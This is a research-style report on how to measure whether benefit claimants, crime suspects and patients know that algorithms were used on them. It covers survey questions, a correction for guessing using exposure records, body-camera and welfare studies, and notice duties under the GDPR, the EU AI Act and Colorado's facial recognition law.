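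People also learn about online algorithms in ways that claimants cannot. Someone who watches three cooking videos and is then offered ten more can work out why, and can check by watching something else. Joan gets one letter and has no way to experiment. The AMCA scale's questions on interplay would make little sense to her, because she does not train the fraud model by using it.

A test also needs correct answers to mark against, and these are much harder to establish for public services. Every Netflix user gets recommendations, but police use of facial recognition and council scoring of claims vary from place to place. Officials may also refuse to say how a system works. DWP, for example, will not reveal which details of a request its Advances model uses, so nobody outside the department could mark an answer about them.

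The scales would also need new trials. If most claimants got nearly every question wrong, their scores would bunch near zero and the scales couldn't show which groups knew more. Researchers could still use the German method. They would write many questions about one agency, include some false statements, try them on claimants and discard the questions that don't distinguish people who know more from those who know less.

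### Tests and scenarios

Tests remove the effect of people's confidence, and some evidence suggests that they measure actual knowledge or skill. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, and cut them to 107 and then to 51 after trying them on 514 people. Scores on their test correlated at 0.58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge, but at 0.04 with the same people's self-ratings. Verí also describes a 20-question test of generative AI literacy that predicted students' performance on tasks with an AI tool better than their self-ratings did.

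A multiple-choice question is too easy if people can rule out the wrong answers without knowing the right one. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Asked to pick what chatbots do from a list, 86 per cent correctly chose writing and answering questions with text, although 42 per cent had never used a chatbot. Many may have known the answer from the news, but they could also have ruled out unlikely options. Even with four equally plausible answers, about a quarter of people who knew nothing would guess correctly.

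Technical terms can also make a test too hard. Zhang and colleagues criticise questions that depend on them, because a wrong answer may mean only that the person doesn't know the word.

Scenarios help by making an abstract subject concrete. Zhang's team gave teachers realistic classroom situations and asked which task suited a particular chatbot setting. A survey for claimants could describe a woman whose payment stops the day after she changes her address, and ask what might have happened. The answers can show whether people understand that software might start a review that an official then carries out. Because the story may itself teach people about the software, it has to come after any questions about what they already knew. A claimant may also understand the story without knowing that the same thing happened to her.

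### Exposure that people never saw

People cannot report something that was hidden from them, however the question is worded. The researchers from the two British institutes asked about direct experience of only two of their eight technologies, general-purpose language models and mental health chatbots, because generative AI had become prominent so quickly. They left the question out for the other six because people would probably find it hard to say whether they had encountered them, and gave AI that supports loan decisions as an example.

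The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether a healthcare provider had used AI on them, and 46 per cent were not sure. *Algorithmic Decision Making Systems* (Müller, Aysolmaz and Meacham, 2020), a Dutch survey from 2019, covered both people's knowledge of automated decision services and their experience of them. Someone may answer yes to a question about experience when no such system was used on them, or may correctly answer no.

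Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about something people did see. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a survey in which 99 per cent of Americans had used a product with AI features. People can say which products they use, and researchers can find out which of those contain AI. Similarly, a survey could ask whether someone had requested an advance on Universal Credit in the past year. If software scored every request, everyone who said yes would have been scored, whether or not they knew it. This method fails when officials use a system selectively. People can report an arrest, for example, but not whether police ran a face search beforehand.

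### People whom surveys miss

Most surveys on this subject take place online, and people who seldom use the internet are the least likely to answer them. Suppose a quarter of an agency's claimants are offline, and 4 per cent of them know about the agency's software, compared with 20 per cent of the other claimants. An online survey would put awareness at 20 per cent, when the true figure is 16 per cent.

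The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government survey that tracks opinion over time, adds a smaller set of telephone interviews to include people with very low digital engagement. The British survey of eight technologies also interviewed 222 people by telephone. They were a small part of the sample, but 65 per cent of them had low digital skills. The survey's researchers still think they reached too few such people. Their panel held little information on members' skills or on whether they could afford to go online, so they had to choose people by basic internet use.

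Test developers have the same difficulty. The 514 people who tried out the German-language AI test came from an online panel. Of these, 38 per cent were students and about 20 per cent had a background in informatics or data science. A question that was easy for them could be very hard for a typical claimant.

It can also be hard to recruit enough respondents from small minority groups. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers wanted at least 380 from each minority ethnic group they studied. They compared nine survey companies and chose the one best able to reach enough people, but its panel had only 353 Black members. They invited all of them, and 198 (56 per cent) replied. They reached their target for Asian respondents, with 433.

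With 198 people, the margin of error for a percentage near 50 is seven points, compared with about five if there had been 380. Weighting widens it further. The survey could still show that Black respondents were more concerned about police facial recognition than the public as a whole, because the difference was 18 points, but it could not reliably detect a difference in awareness of a few points. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a British survey from December 2025, included 250 Black respondents, for a margin of about six points before weighting. Even a sample of 380 would combine people of Caribbean and African descent, whose experience of the police and benefits offices may differ.

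Larger samples of small groups require more money or a shorter questionnaire. In their first survey, in 2022/23, the two institutes covered 17 uses of AI but asked each respondent only some of the questions, which made the samples for minority groups even smaller. In the second, they asked everyone every question and had to cut the list to eight uses. An agency surveying its own claimants has an easier task because it can select as many people as it needs from each group in its files.

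### A model questionnaire

The four questions below would suit claimants whom Joan's agency has paid or reviewed in the past year. Each covers one kind of awareness. They use the term "computer program", in keeping with the plain vocabulary of the Swedish survey.

| Kind of awareness | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| System | As far as you know, does the agency use either of these? (a) A computer program that picks out claims for staff to check. (b) A computer program that compares the handwriting on claim forms. | For each: yes, no, not sure |
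| Personal | In the past 12 months, has the agency used a computer program to assess your own claim? | Yes, no, not sure. If yes: how do you know? (I was told; I read it; I worked it out; I guessed) |
| Influence | If yes: what happened as a result? | The program stopped or changed my payment; it picked out my claim and staff then decided; nothing changed; something else; not sure |
| Rights | If the agency stopped your payment and you disagreed, could you do any of these? (a) Ask for the reasons. (b) Appeal. (c) Choose which official looks at your claim again. | For each: yes, no, not sure |

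The handwriting program and the right to choose an official are made up, and the agency would have to confirm that neither exists. Respondents should see the questions one at a time. If there is room for a fifth question, the survey could open with "How do you think the agency decides which claims to check?" This question does not mention computers, so anyone who brings them up does so unprompted.

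The follow-up question about how people know is meant to separate knowledge from guesswork. A claimant who answers yes and then says she guessed does not have personal awareness, even if she is right. "I worked it out" is harder to classify. It would count as personal awareness if the claimant had read that the agency scores every claim, but not if she had only found the letter suspicious, so an interviewer should ask for details.

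Few people will reach the influence question. If 1,000 claimants take part and 8 per cent say that a program assessed their claim, only 80 will answer it, and the margin of error will be about 11 points. Eighty answers are too few to describe in detail what informed claimants believe. The small number matters less for estimating the gap in influence awareness, because the other 920 also lack that awareness if the software scored them.

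Researchers can mark answers to the systems and rights questions once they know what software the agency uses and what the law allows. They can't mark the personal and influence questions this way. Joan might correctly answer that a program picked out her claim and an official then stopped her payment. The man whose review began with a neighbour's tip-off might give the same answers and be wrong about the program, and researchers couldn't tell from the survey alone which of them was right.

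## Measuring awareness against records of who was affected

An agency's files could show that Joan was right about the computer program and that the man whose review began with a tip-off was wrong. Researchers can use the same files to estimate how many people really know. They use exposure records, which are an agency's own logs of whose cases a system processed, to sample people who appear in the logs and comparable people who do not. They then ask everyone the same question.

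### Separating knowledge from guesses

Suppose a benefits agency is trying out fraud software in half of its offices. Claimants at those offices are exposed, and the rest are unexposed. Researchers ask both groups, "In the past 12 months, has the agency used a computer program to assess your own claim?"

Let *H* (for hits) be the share of exposed people who say yes, and *F* (for false alarms) the share of unexposed people who do. Everyone counted in *F* has false awareness, because no program assessed their claims. Let *k* be the share of exposed people who really know.

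An exposed claimant may say yes because she knows, or because she doesn't know and guesses. If people who don't know guess yes as often as unexposed people do, the guessers make up a share (1 − *k*)*F* of the exposed group. So

*H* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*F*

Multiplying out gives *H* − *F* = *k*(1 − *F*), and therefore

*k* = (*H* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

The gap in personal awareness is 1 − *k*. Subtracting *F* from *H* would underestimate *k*, because only the people who don't know are guessing. If both groups say yes equally often, *k* is zero, however many people say yes.

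### An example with 800 claimants

The researchers question 400 people in each group. Sixty exposed claimants say yes, so *H* is 15 per cent, and 32 unexposed claimants say yes, so *F* is 8 per cent. Then

*k* = (0.15 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.076

About 30 of the 400 exposed claimants, or 7.6 per cent, know. The other 30 yes answers were guesses by 8 per cent of the remaining 370.

Both *H* and *F* come from samples, so both add to the uncertainty in *k*. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of *k* is approximately

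√[ *H*(1 − *H*) / *n*(1 − *F*)² + *F*(1 − *F*)(1 − *H*)² / *n*(1 − *F*)⁴ ]

The standard error in this example is 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 12 per cent. The researchers would need 1,600 people in each group to halve the width of that interval.

An agency that surveyed only exposed claimants would report that 15 per cent knew, about twice the best estimate, and would put the gap in personal awareness at 85 per cent instead of 92. The uncorrected figure can mislead even more about change. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about welfare algorithms, and a year later 26 per cent of exposed claimants and 20 per cent of unexposed claimants say yes. The agency could report that awareness had risen from 15 to 26 per cent. But *k* is now 0.06 / 0.80, or 7.5 per cent, so the story has made people more likely to guess yes without increasing the share who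 know about their own cases.

### When the two groups guess differently

The calculation assumes that people who don't know are equally likely to guess yes in both groups. That assumption would fail if the software sent many claims for review while the offices without it paid nearly everyone on time, because a worrying letter could make a claimant suspect a computer, and someone whose money arrives as usual has no reason to think about it. If 12 per cent of the uninformed people in the exposed group guessed yes, instead of 8, *k* would be only 3.4 per cent. If 15 per cent did, nobody in the example would really know.

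Researchers can reduce this error by comparing people who had similar experiences, such as claimants whom the agency reviewed in the same month and sent the same letter. The Dutch tax authority unintentionally created a suitable comparison group when it sent much the same letters to parents it picked because they received large benefits as to parents its model picked.

The comparison group can also guess too little. If officials told the man in the other queue that a neighbour had reported him, he would confidently answer no. If many unexposed people were like him, *F* would be too low and *k* too high.

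Errors in the logs also affect the estimate. If 15 per cent of the people the agency lists as exposed were not exposed, the calculation gives only 85 per cent of the true *k*, so an estimate of 7.6 per cent would mean a true figure of about 9 per cent.

### Body cameras in Maryland and Washington

No one appears to have published such a comparison for an algorithmic system in a public service. The closest real case concerns police body cameras. Davis and Johnson (2019), in *Do Body Cameras Affect the Quality of Victim-Police Interactions in Field Interviews?*, studied 14 police squads in Prince George's County, Maryland. Seven wore cameras, and each was matched with a squad that patrolled the same area without them. Three of the camera squads had instructions to tell victims they were being recorded and to stop recording if the victims objected.

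The police sent the researchers weekly logs with victims' names and telephone numbers. The researchers contacted 1,237 victims, first by text message and then by phone, and 451 (37 per cent) replied. One question was whether they knew if the officer had been recording them. Ten per cent said yes where squads recorded as usual, and 9 per cent where officers were supposed to announce it, but so did 9 per cent where the officers had no cameras.

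For the two camera groups combined, *H* is about 9.5 per cent and *F* is 9 per cent, so *k* is around half of one per cent. Given chance variation, the true figure could be as high as about 6 or 7 per cent. A survey of only the camera groups would have suggested that nearly one in ten victims had noticed.

For *Assessing citizen perceptions of body-worn cameras after encounters with police*, White, Todak and Gaub telephoned 249 people in Spokane, Washington, in 2015, all of whom police had recorded. Of these, 28 per cent said they were aware of the camera. Without an unexposed group, the survey cannot show how many of that 28 per cent were guessing. If 9 per cent of the unaware guessed yes, as in Maryland, *k* would be 21 per cent, and if 20 per cent did, it would be 10 per cent. Guessing was evidently a problem elsewhere, since Justice Roundtable's *How Body Cameras Affect Community Members’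 Perceptions of Police* (2017) summarises a randomised trial in which people often misremembered whether the officer had worn a camera.

### Benefit cuts in California

Researchers studying benefit cuts, not software, have linked official records to a survey. For *The Logic of Sanctioning Welfare Recipients*, Hasenfeld, Ghose and Larson (2004) sampled single mothers from the welfare records of four Californian counties. The records showed which women had their payments cut because they broke work rules. The researchers asked the women by telephone whether their payments had been cut for this reason, avoiding the word "sanction" because many recipients did not understand it.

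Of the 453 women with a cut on record, 41 per cent did not know about it. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers left out women who said they were exempt from the rules. Many recipients had jobs, and their payments often changed with their earnings, so they could easily mistake a penalty for the effect of higher earnings.

The study also provides a rough check on guessing. Of another 749 women with no cut on record, 89, or about 12 per cent, reported one. Hasenfeld and colleagues explain that the counties penalised these women after the period covered by the records. If so, hardly anyone guessed and the gap is 41 per cent. If all 89 were mistaken, *H* is 59 per cent, *F* is 12 per cent and *k* is about 53 per cent, so the gap is 47 per cent. This calculation ignores the study's weighting, but it shows that even a linked study needs records up to the day of the interview.

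The interviews took place on average 16 months after the cut. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a woman knew of her cut fell by about 5 or 6 per cent with each month, roughly halving over a year. The researchers still played down forgetting, because the cuts women knew about were on average only 1.3 months more recent than the cuts they did not know about. An agency that wants to know what claimants understood at the time should ask within weeks, as the Maryland researchers did.

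The Californian team also had trouble finding people, with addresses and telephone numbers for only 1,586 of the 3,414 women in its sampling frame. Of those, 77 per cent responded, which is about 36 per cent of the frame. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in age, ethnicity, native language and number of children, but they may have differed in whether they received their post, which could strongly affect whether they knew what the welfare office had done.

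### What hospitals could add

Hospitals already choose patients to survey by whether their doctor used a particular tool. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh et al., 2026) reports 2,202 responses from Stanford patients whose doctors had used software that records a visit and drafts the notes. Seventy per cent found it helpful. But the survey did not measure whether patients had known about the software, and the questionnaire mentioned "the secure recording AI tool", so anyone who had not noticed it learned of it there.

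*The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) also included an unexposed group. It compared the satisfaction of 8,120 patients in Emory University's hospital system in Atlanta according to whether their doctor had used an ambient listening tool. Asking every patient one more question would have been enough to calculate *k*. If the patients had been split evenly between the groups and had answered like the 800 claimants, the margin of error would have been about 1.5 points. *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, an entry in the ISRCTN register of clinical trials, describes a study that introduces the tools at random and then surveys patients. Random assignment would make it much more likely that uninformed patients in both groups guess alike.

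Doctors at Stanford had to tell patients before switching the note-taker on. Patients are far less likely to notice a risk score, but a hospital that uses one on only some wards could measure awareness of it with the same surveys.

### From exposure to challenge

A single value of *k* does not show why people are unaware. To find out, an agency can follow a group of affected people through each stage, from the software processing their cases to a challenge. The invented example below follows 1,000 people whose cases the system has processed.

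| Stage | People left | Lost at this stage | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system processed their case | 1,000 | – | Exposure records |
| The agency sent them a notice | 900 | 100 | Mailing records |
| They remember the notice | 450 | 450 | Survey |
| They understand that the agency used a system | 180 | 270 | Survey, corrected for guessing |
| They know their rights | 90 | 90 | Survey that includes an invented right |
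| They challenge the decision or the system | 18 | 72 | Complaint and appeal records |

Of the 982 people who never make a challenge, 450 were sent the notice but don't remember it, which is the largest loss at any stage. An agency that knew only that 18 people had challenged might rewrite its leaflet on appeals, even though just 180 people understood that there was a system to challenge.

The stage that loses the most people is not always the best one to repair. If everyone remembered the notice and the later stages kept the same success rates, 36 people would challenge. If only 450 remembered it but all of them understood it, 45 would. The agency should look at both the number and the proportion lost at each stage, and at what each repair would cost. It should also be careful with the last stage, where four in five drop out, because many of those 72 people may think the agency decided their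 case correctly and so have no reason to challenge it.

The table leaves out people who skip a stage. Someone may throw the notice away and hear about the software from a lawyer, and Joan's neighbour knows how to appeal without knowing about any system. The survey should therefore put every question to the whole group, including the 100 people who got no notice.

The Maryland study shows why the early stages need checking. Researchers rode with the police on 32 shifts and saw that, in the squads told to announce the recording, only about one victim in four heard an announcement. From the survey alone, they might have concluded that victims do not take in what officers tell them, when most victims had not heard an announcement. The few announcements do not seem to have made much impression either, as victims did not visibly react to the recording in 98 per cent of the encounters observed with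 these squads.

### Reading the letters

An agency or charity that cannot link records to a survey can use cheaper methods to find some of the points where affected people fail to learn about the software. The simplest is to audit decision letters. Two people read a random sample and note whether each letter tells the recipient that software was involved, what it did, and how to object. If they often disagree, the letters are probably unclear. The audit shows the most that recipients could have learned from the letters, but not how many read or understood them.

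Sweden's Public Employment Service has supplied good material for such an audit. It uses a statistical model to advise caseworkers on whom to enrol in a support scheme called Prepare and Match. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses the wording of the letters that tell jobseekers the result. In the letters, the agency explains that it compared the person's information with "statistics" and lists the main factors, such as length of unemployment and city of residence, but it does not tell jobseekers which parts of the process are automatic.

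Software fills in the letter from a template, and the agency instructs caseworkers not to change the text, but jobseekers would probably suppose that a caseworker weighed the statistics and then wrote it. The template always lists length of unemployment as the most important factor. The agency would score perfectly on a count of letters that mention statistics, so auditors have to compare the wording with how officials actually reach decisions.

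Auditors must also check who gets no letter. The Swedish agency sends written reasons for a refusal only if the jobseeker requests them, so a sample of the letters in its files would miss many of the people with the most reason to object.

In Britain, CPAG compared Universal Credit decision notices with the regulations, which require DWP to tell claimants of their right to appeal and to a written statement of reasons. CPAG found that DWP described appeal rights inaccurately, so claimants could wrongly conclude that they were too late to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, the internal review required before an appeal. In a chain like the one above, such a notice would count as sent but might leave people knowing less about their rights than before.

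### Court files, complaints and advisers

When cases go to court, researchers can match an agency's logs with court files, as The Washington Post did with Miami's facial recognition searches. Matching them shows whether the court files mention the software, but not whether the person affected learned of it some other way. The method suits policing much better than welfare, because few benefit decisions reach a public court.

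Complaint rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If an office that sends notices gets 12 complaints per 1,000 reviews and an office that sends none gets six, the notices may have helped people complain, or the first office may run worse reviews. A low rate can mean that claimants are content or that they don't know they have anything to complain about.

*Contagious Accountability*, by Ariel, Drover and colleagues, shows that a simple comparison over time can be badly misleading. The researchers randomly chose which of 4,264 police shifts would use body cameras, in seven trials with 1,847 officers. Complaints fell by 93 per cent after the trials began, but shifts with and without cameras did not differ significantly. The researchers' explanation was that officers who had got used to the cameras also behaved better on shifts without them. An agency that started sending notices in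 some offices could have the same problem if claimants in different offices talked to each other or staff moved between offices.

Legal-aid and welfare advisers can describe what affected people misunderstand. For its study of Universal Credit, CPAG reviewed about 2,500 cases that advisers had reported through its Early Warning System, and interviewed 13 advisers and 28 claimants. It also sent more than 50 freedom of information requests, so it did not have to rely on what clients knew. Such evidence can reveal a fault in a letter within weeks, long before a survey could.

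Advisers cannot say what share of claimants know about an algorithm, because they meet only people who sought help, and claimants who never suspect a mistake don't seek it. Advisers, like Miami's chief public defender, may also not know which of their clients' cases involved software. A researcher could still get a useful figure by asking each of 50 advisers how many of their last 20 clients had mentioned a computer before the adviser did. A figure near zero would be a strong warning that awareness is low among claimants generally, since people who seek advice have probably thought harder about their case than most.

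### Getting hold of the records

The main obstacle to the full method is that the agency holds the exposure records and may not want anyone to measure how many people it failed to inform. Most of the police departments that The Post approached sent no arrest records. Even agencies that share their records set limits. Hasenfeld and colleagues had restricted access to the Californian records and could follow the women for only about six months after a first cut.

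When researchers have no records, they have to ask people about their contact with an agency. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* did this, but it could not determine which respondents an algorithm had scored, so nobody can calculate *k* from its results.

Privacy law is a further obstacle. Maryland's police gave researchers victims' names, telephone numbers, ages and genders. A list of people whom software had flagged for fraud would be more sensitive, because being on it implies suspicion. In the European Union, the GDPR requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and sets stricter conditions for data about criminal offences.

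The agency can reduce the risk by drawing the samples and sending the invitations itself. It can give each person a code that shows only whether they were exposed, so that researchers receive the code and the answers but no name. Stanford's hospitals did something similar, sending their questions in the usual email survey after a visit. But claimants may answer cautiously if the invitation comes from the body that pays them, or may suspect that the survey is another check. An independent survey firm could collect the answers, and its interviewers should not know who belongs to which group.

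### Surveys that inform the people they question

Researchers who study data breaches already use exposure records and have met this difficulty. Mayer, Zou and colleagues, in *Now I'm a bit angry*, showed 413 people up to three breaches that had exposed their email address and other information. Seventy-three per cent of participants had been in at least one breach, and participants had not known about 74 per cent of the breaches affecting them. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) uses a similar questionnaire, which shows people a breach from the database Have I Been Pwned and asks whether they were aware of it "prior to our study". An awareness survey could copy its follow-up question, which asks people who choose "unsure" to explain why.

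This approach makes the question concrete and ensures that every participant was affected. But participants see the answer before they report what they already knew, and some may be embarrassed to admit they had no idea. There is also no unaffected group to show how often people wrongly claim to have known, since researchers could hardly tell someone about a breach that never happened.

Researchers who compare exposed and unexposed claimants can wait until after the survey to reveal anything. They then have to decide whether to tell exposed people what the records show. Withholding this seems wrong when someone has lost money, but telling them means that nobody in the sample can take part in a later survey of awareness.

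Researchers can sometimes measure awareness without asking people about it. *What breach?* (2020) used records of people's web browsing to study their awareness of security incidents. A follow-up survey of 109 participants suggested that the records covered about 57 per cent of their browsing. A benefits agency could count how many claimants opened its web page about fraud software, which would show how few could have learned from it. The count would not show whether those readers understood that the software had scored them, and tracking individual claimants' browsing to find out would be more intrusive than a survey.

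### When the system scores everyone

The method requires people whose cases the system did not process, but some systems process every case. Joan's agency runs its software over every current claim. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses its statistical tool on jobseekers when they register, according to its *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*. Unexposed jobseekers would have to be people who had not registered, and they would know little about what the agency does.

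The best time to find a comparison group is while an agency is introducing a system, before it covers every area. Sweden launched Prepare and Match in 2020 and extended it to the whole country in 2021, so until then researchers could probably have compared jobseekers in areas with and without it.

It can instead estimate guessing by asking about an invented system. Joan's agency might ask claimants whether it had used a program to compare the handwriting on their claim forms, and use the share who say yes as *F*. The result depends on how believable the invention is. If 15 per cent say that a program assessed their claim and 3 per cent say yes about the handwriting, *k* is 12.4 per cent. If a more believable invention drew 10 per cent, *k* would be 5.6 per cent. The agency would do better to try several inventions and publish the range of results than to rely on one.

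Another solution is to ask about something that happened to only some people. DWP's Advances model refers high-risk requests to employees, who also review some requests that the department chose at random. People in both groups get the same review, so they should have similar reasons to suspect a computer. Researchers could ask both groups whether a program had rated their request as risky. If they left out randomly chosen people who had also scored high, any yes answers from the rest of that group would be guesses.

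The comparison would show how many high scorers knew that a score had led to their review, which is part of influence awareness. It would not cover the much larger number of people whose requests went through without a review. If the model scores every request, there is no unscored group to compare those people with, and DWP would have to use an invented system to estimate how many of them know.

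## Whether notices, registers and outreach close the gap

Suppose Joan's agency finds that 92 per cent of the claimants it scored do not know they were scored. It could put a notice in its letters, publish an entry in a public register, or ask advisers, community groups and journalists to tell people. A notice can reach everyone whose case the software processed. Few claimants would open a register, though advisers and reporters who read it can tell others. Outreach reaches whoever turns up or reads the news.

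### What a notice would have to contain

What a notice can teach depends on its wording. Joan's agency might add any of these sentences to the letter that suspends her payment.

| Sentence in the letter | Awareness it could raise |
|---|---|
| "We may use automated tools to process claims." | System awareness, vaguely |
| "A computer program scored your claim." | Personal awareness |
| "The program picked out your claim for a check, and an official then stopped your payment because we have no tenancy agreement for your new address." | Influence awareness |
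| "You can ask for our reasons, and you can appeal." | Rights awareness |

An agency that sends only the sentence with "may" can truthfully say that it informs claimants, but each of them can assume that the tools were used on someone else. DWP's privacy policy has the same weakness. Keeping a notice short doesn't require vagueness, since all four sentences together total fewer than 70 words.

### What EU data protection law requires

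The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to tell people in plain language why they use their data, usually when they collect it. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the organisation must also say so, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. People can also ask for this information later.

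Joan would probably get little from these rules, because an official suspended her payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If officials at Joan's agency suspended nearly every claim that scored above 0.75 without looking further, a lawyer could argue that the score was the decision. But the official who handled her claim noticed a missing tenancy agreement, which makes that argument hard to win.

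A phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The ruling helps people who already know enough to ask for an explanation, but if the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right.

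The GDPR also lets an agency give most of the required information in a privacy policy, months before any decision, so it can comply without mentioning software in the letter that stops someone's payments. The rules may soon change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying them (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

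### The AI Act's duty to tell people

The EU's AI Act comes closer to what Joan needs. The European Commission's *Article 26* says an organisation must inform people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This includes decision support, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly leave out. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

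This duty does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it along with most other rules on high-risk systems. The dates below come from the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most general rules, including those on chatbots and emotion recognition |
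| 2 December 2027 | The duty to tell people that a listed high-risk system is used on them |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duty for older systems that public authorities use, if nobody has significantly changed their design |

Under the AI Act, a benefits agency that introduced a fraud model in November 2027 and did not change its design could therefore wait until August 2030 to tell people about it. Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by citing late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Agencies don't need a technical standard to add a sentence to a letter, but the duty to inform was delayed too because it is in the same part of the Act as the technical requirements.

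According to the law firm Reed Smith, the duties that took effect in August 2026 cover AI that interacts directly with people, artificially generated content, and software that reads emotions or sorts people by their physical features. A claimant must now be able to tell when she is chatting with a machine on the agency's website. She does not yet have a matching right to be told that a machine scored her claim, although she is much less likely to notice this herself.

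The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone whom a decision seriously affects can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, which is close to influence awareness. This article was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so a claimant who invoked it today would probably fail. Even after that, it will help only people who ask, and most will ask only if a notice or another person has told them about the system.

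Some affected people will get no notice even in 2030, because the Act covers AI and its definition leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote, such as the Dutch comparison of water use with household size. It is also unclear whether every welfare fraud model is high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency could argue that its model only chooses which claims to check, and that officials assess eligibility and make the decisions.

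Police have weaker duties to inform people. They follow a 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement instead of the AI Act's notice requirement, and the directive lets national laws protect investigations by delaying or restricting what police tell individuals. The AI Act will, however, require police to document every retrospective face search in the case file and to send regulators annual reports. An instruction not to document a search, like the one in Coral Springs, would then be unlawful in Europe. A suspect's lawyer might find the search in the file, but the Act does not oblige police to point it out.

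### Colorado's law on facial recognition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 22-113* (2022) already requires a public agency that has used facial recognition on a criminal defendant to tell the defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial". The law took effect on 10 August 2022, according to Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-18-306* (2026). The law also forbids police to use a match as the only basis for probable cause, the standard of evidence they need for an arrest.

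The best evidence that the law works comes from Arvada, a city near Denver. Its police gave The Washington Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use of the technology since the law passed. Miami's police, with no such law, disclosed it to about one person in 16. But this compares two different departments, and there is no figure for Arvada before 2022, so its police may have been unusually careful even without the law. The newspaper also found that police in other places with new transparency rules either seldom used the technology or did not disclose it.

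The Arvada Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) sets out how defendants should learn that police used the technology. Officers tell the prosecutor about any use in a criminal case, and the prosecutor tells the defence during discovery, when each side shares its evidence. In Miami, the information usually didn't reach the prosecutor. To guard against this, Arvada makes officers log every search, even one that produces no lead. A supervisor reviews a random selection of the cases every three months.

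Those logs record exposure, so a researcher with access to them could ask defendants what they remember being told. The documents the newspaper saw prove that the information was disclosed, but not that defendants were aware of it. A defendant whose lawyer received the information in a thick file may never have heard about it.

The duty covers only defendants. Colorado Public Radio's *Colorado law enforcement welcomes speedy AI facial recognition technology along with rules* (2024) describes an Arvada officer who was trying to talk a woman down from a high ledge and suspected she had given a false name. He photographed her, found her real name with a face search, and used it while talking to her. Officers then got her to safety. Nobody had accused her of a crime, so the law gave her no right to learn about the search. The law also doesn't protect someone whom police question after a wrong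 match but never charge.

Notice "prior to trial" may also come too late. Quran Reid spent six days in jail and never went to trial, so a police promise to tell him before trial would not have shortened his detention. Defendants who plead guilty, as Francisco Arteaga did, need the information before they accept a deal, and the law does not define "timely".

Colorado's law may also have reduced the number of people searched without knowing it, by making facial recognition harder for agencies to adopt. An agency must publish a detailed report, invite comments and hold at least three public meetings before it starts using the technology. By July 2024 only six agencies in the state, most of them very small, had full authorisation to use it in investigations. The Denver police and several other large forces did not use it. A city that wants its police to use facial recognition would see this as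 a drawback.

### What patients want to be told

American patients want to be told when AI is used in their care, especially for medical decisions. The table shows the responses when Yam and colleagues asked whether a healthcare provider should tell people about AI used for particular tasks.

| Task | Should tell | Need not tell | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
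| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes in an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order repeat prescriptions | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

Many patients want providers to ask permission to use AI, not just notify them. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports a November 2025 survey of about 1,000 American adults by the company Verasight. For clinical purposes such as diagnosis, 54 per cent wanted providers to ask permission each time they use AI, 32 per cent wanted only to be notified and 14 per cent wanted neither. For billing and scheduling, the figures were 45, 39 and 16 per cent.

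The surveys differ on minor tasks. A third of Yam and colleagues' respondents said they did not need to be told about AI in scheduling, but only 16 per cent of Verasight's wanted neither notice nor permission for administrative uses. Verasight's answer options may explain some of the difference, because notice looks like a modest compromise next to a request for permission.

People may also want notice more after learning what AI can do. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, describes a study in which more than 2,000 adults watched a video about possible uses of AI in care. Almost 63 per cent then said it was "very true" that being notified was important to them, and 4.8 per cent said it was not important. Most patients have not seen such a video, so they may be less interested in a real notice.

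None of these surveys shows that patients would read the notices they ask for, and the people BritainThinks interviewed doubted they would use such information.

### Too many notices

The main practical objection is notice fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention to messages they receive too often. If a hospital used AI for all six tasks in the table and sent a notice about each, a patient's chance of reading the one about her scan might be 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it were the only notice. She would probably know less about the use of AI that matters most to her, despite being sent more information.

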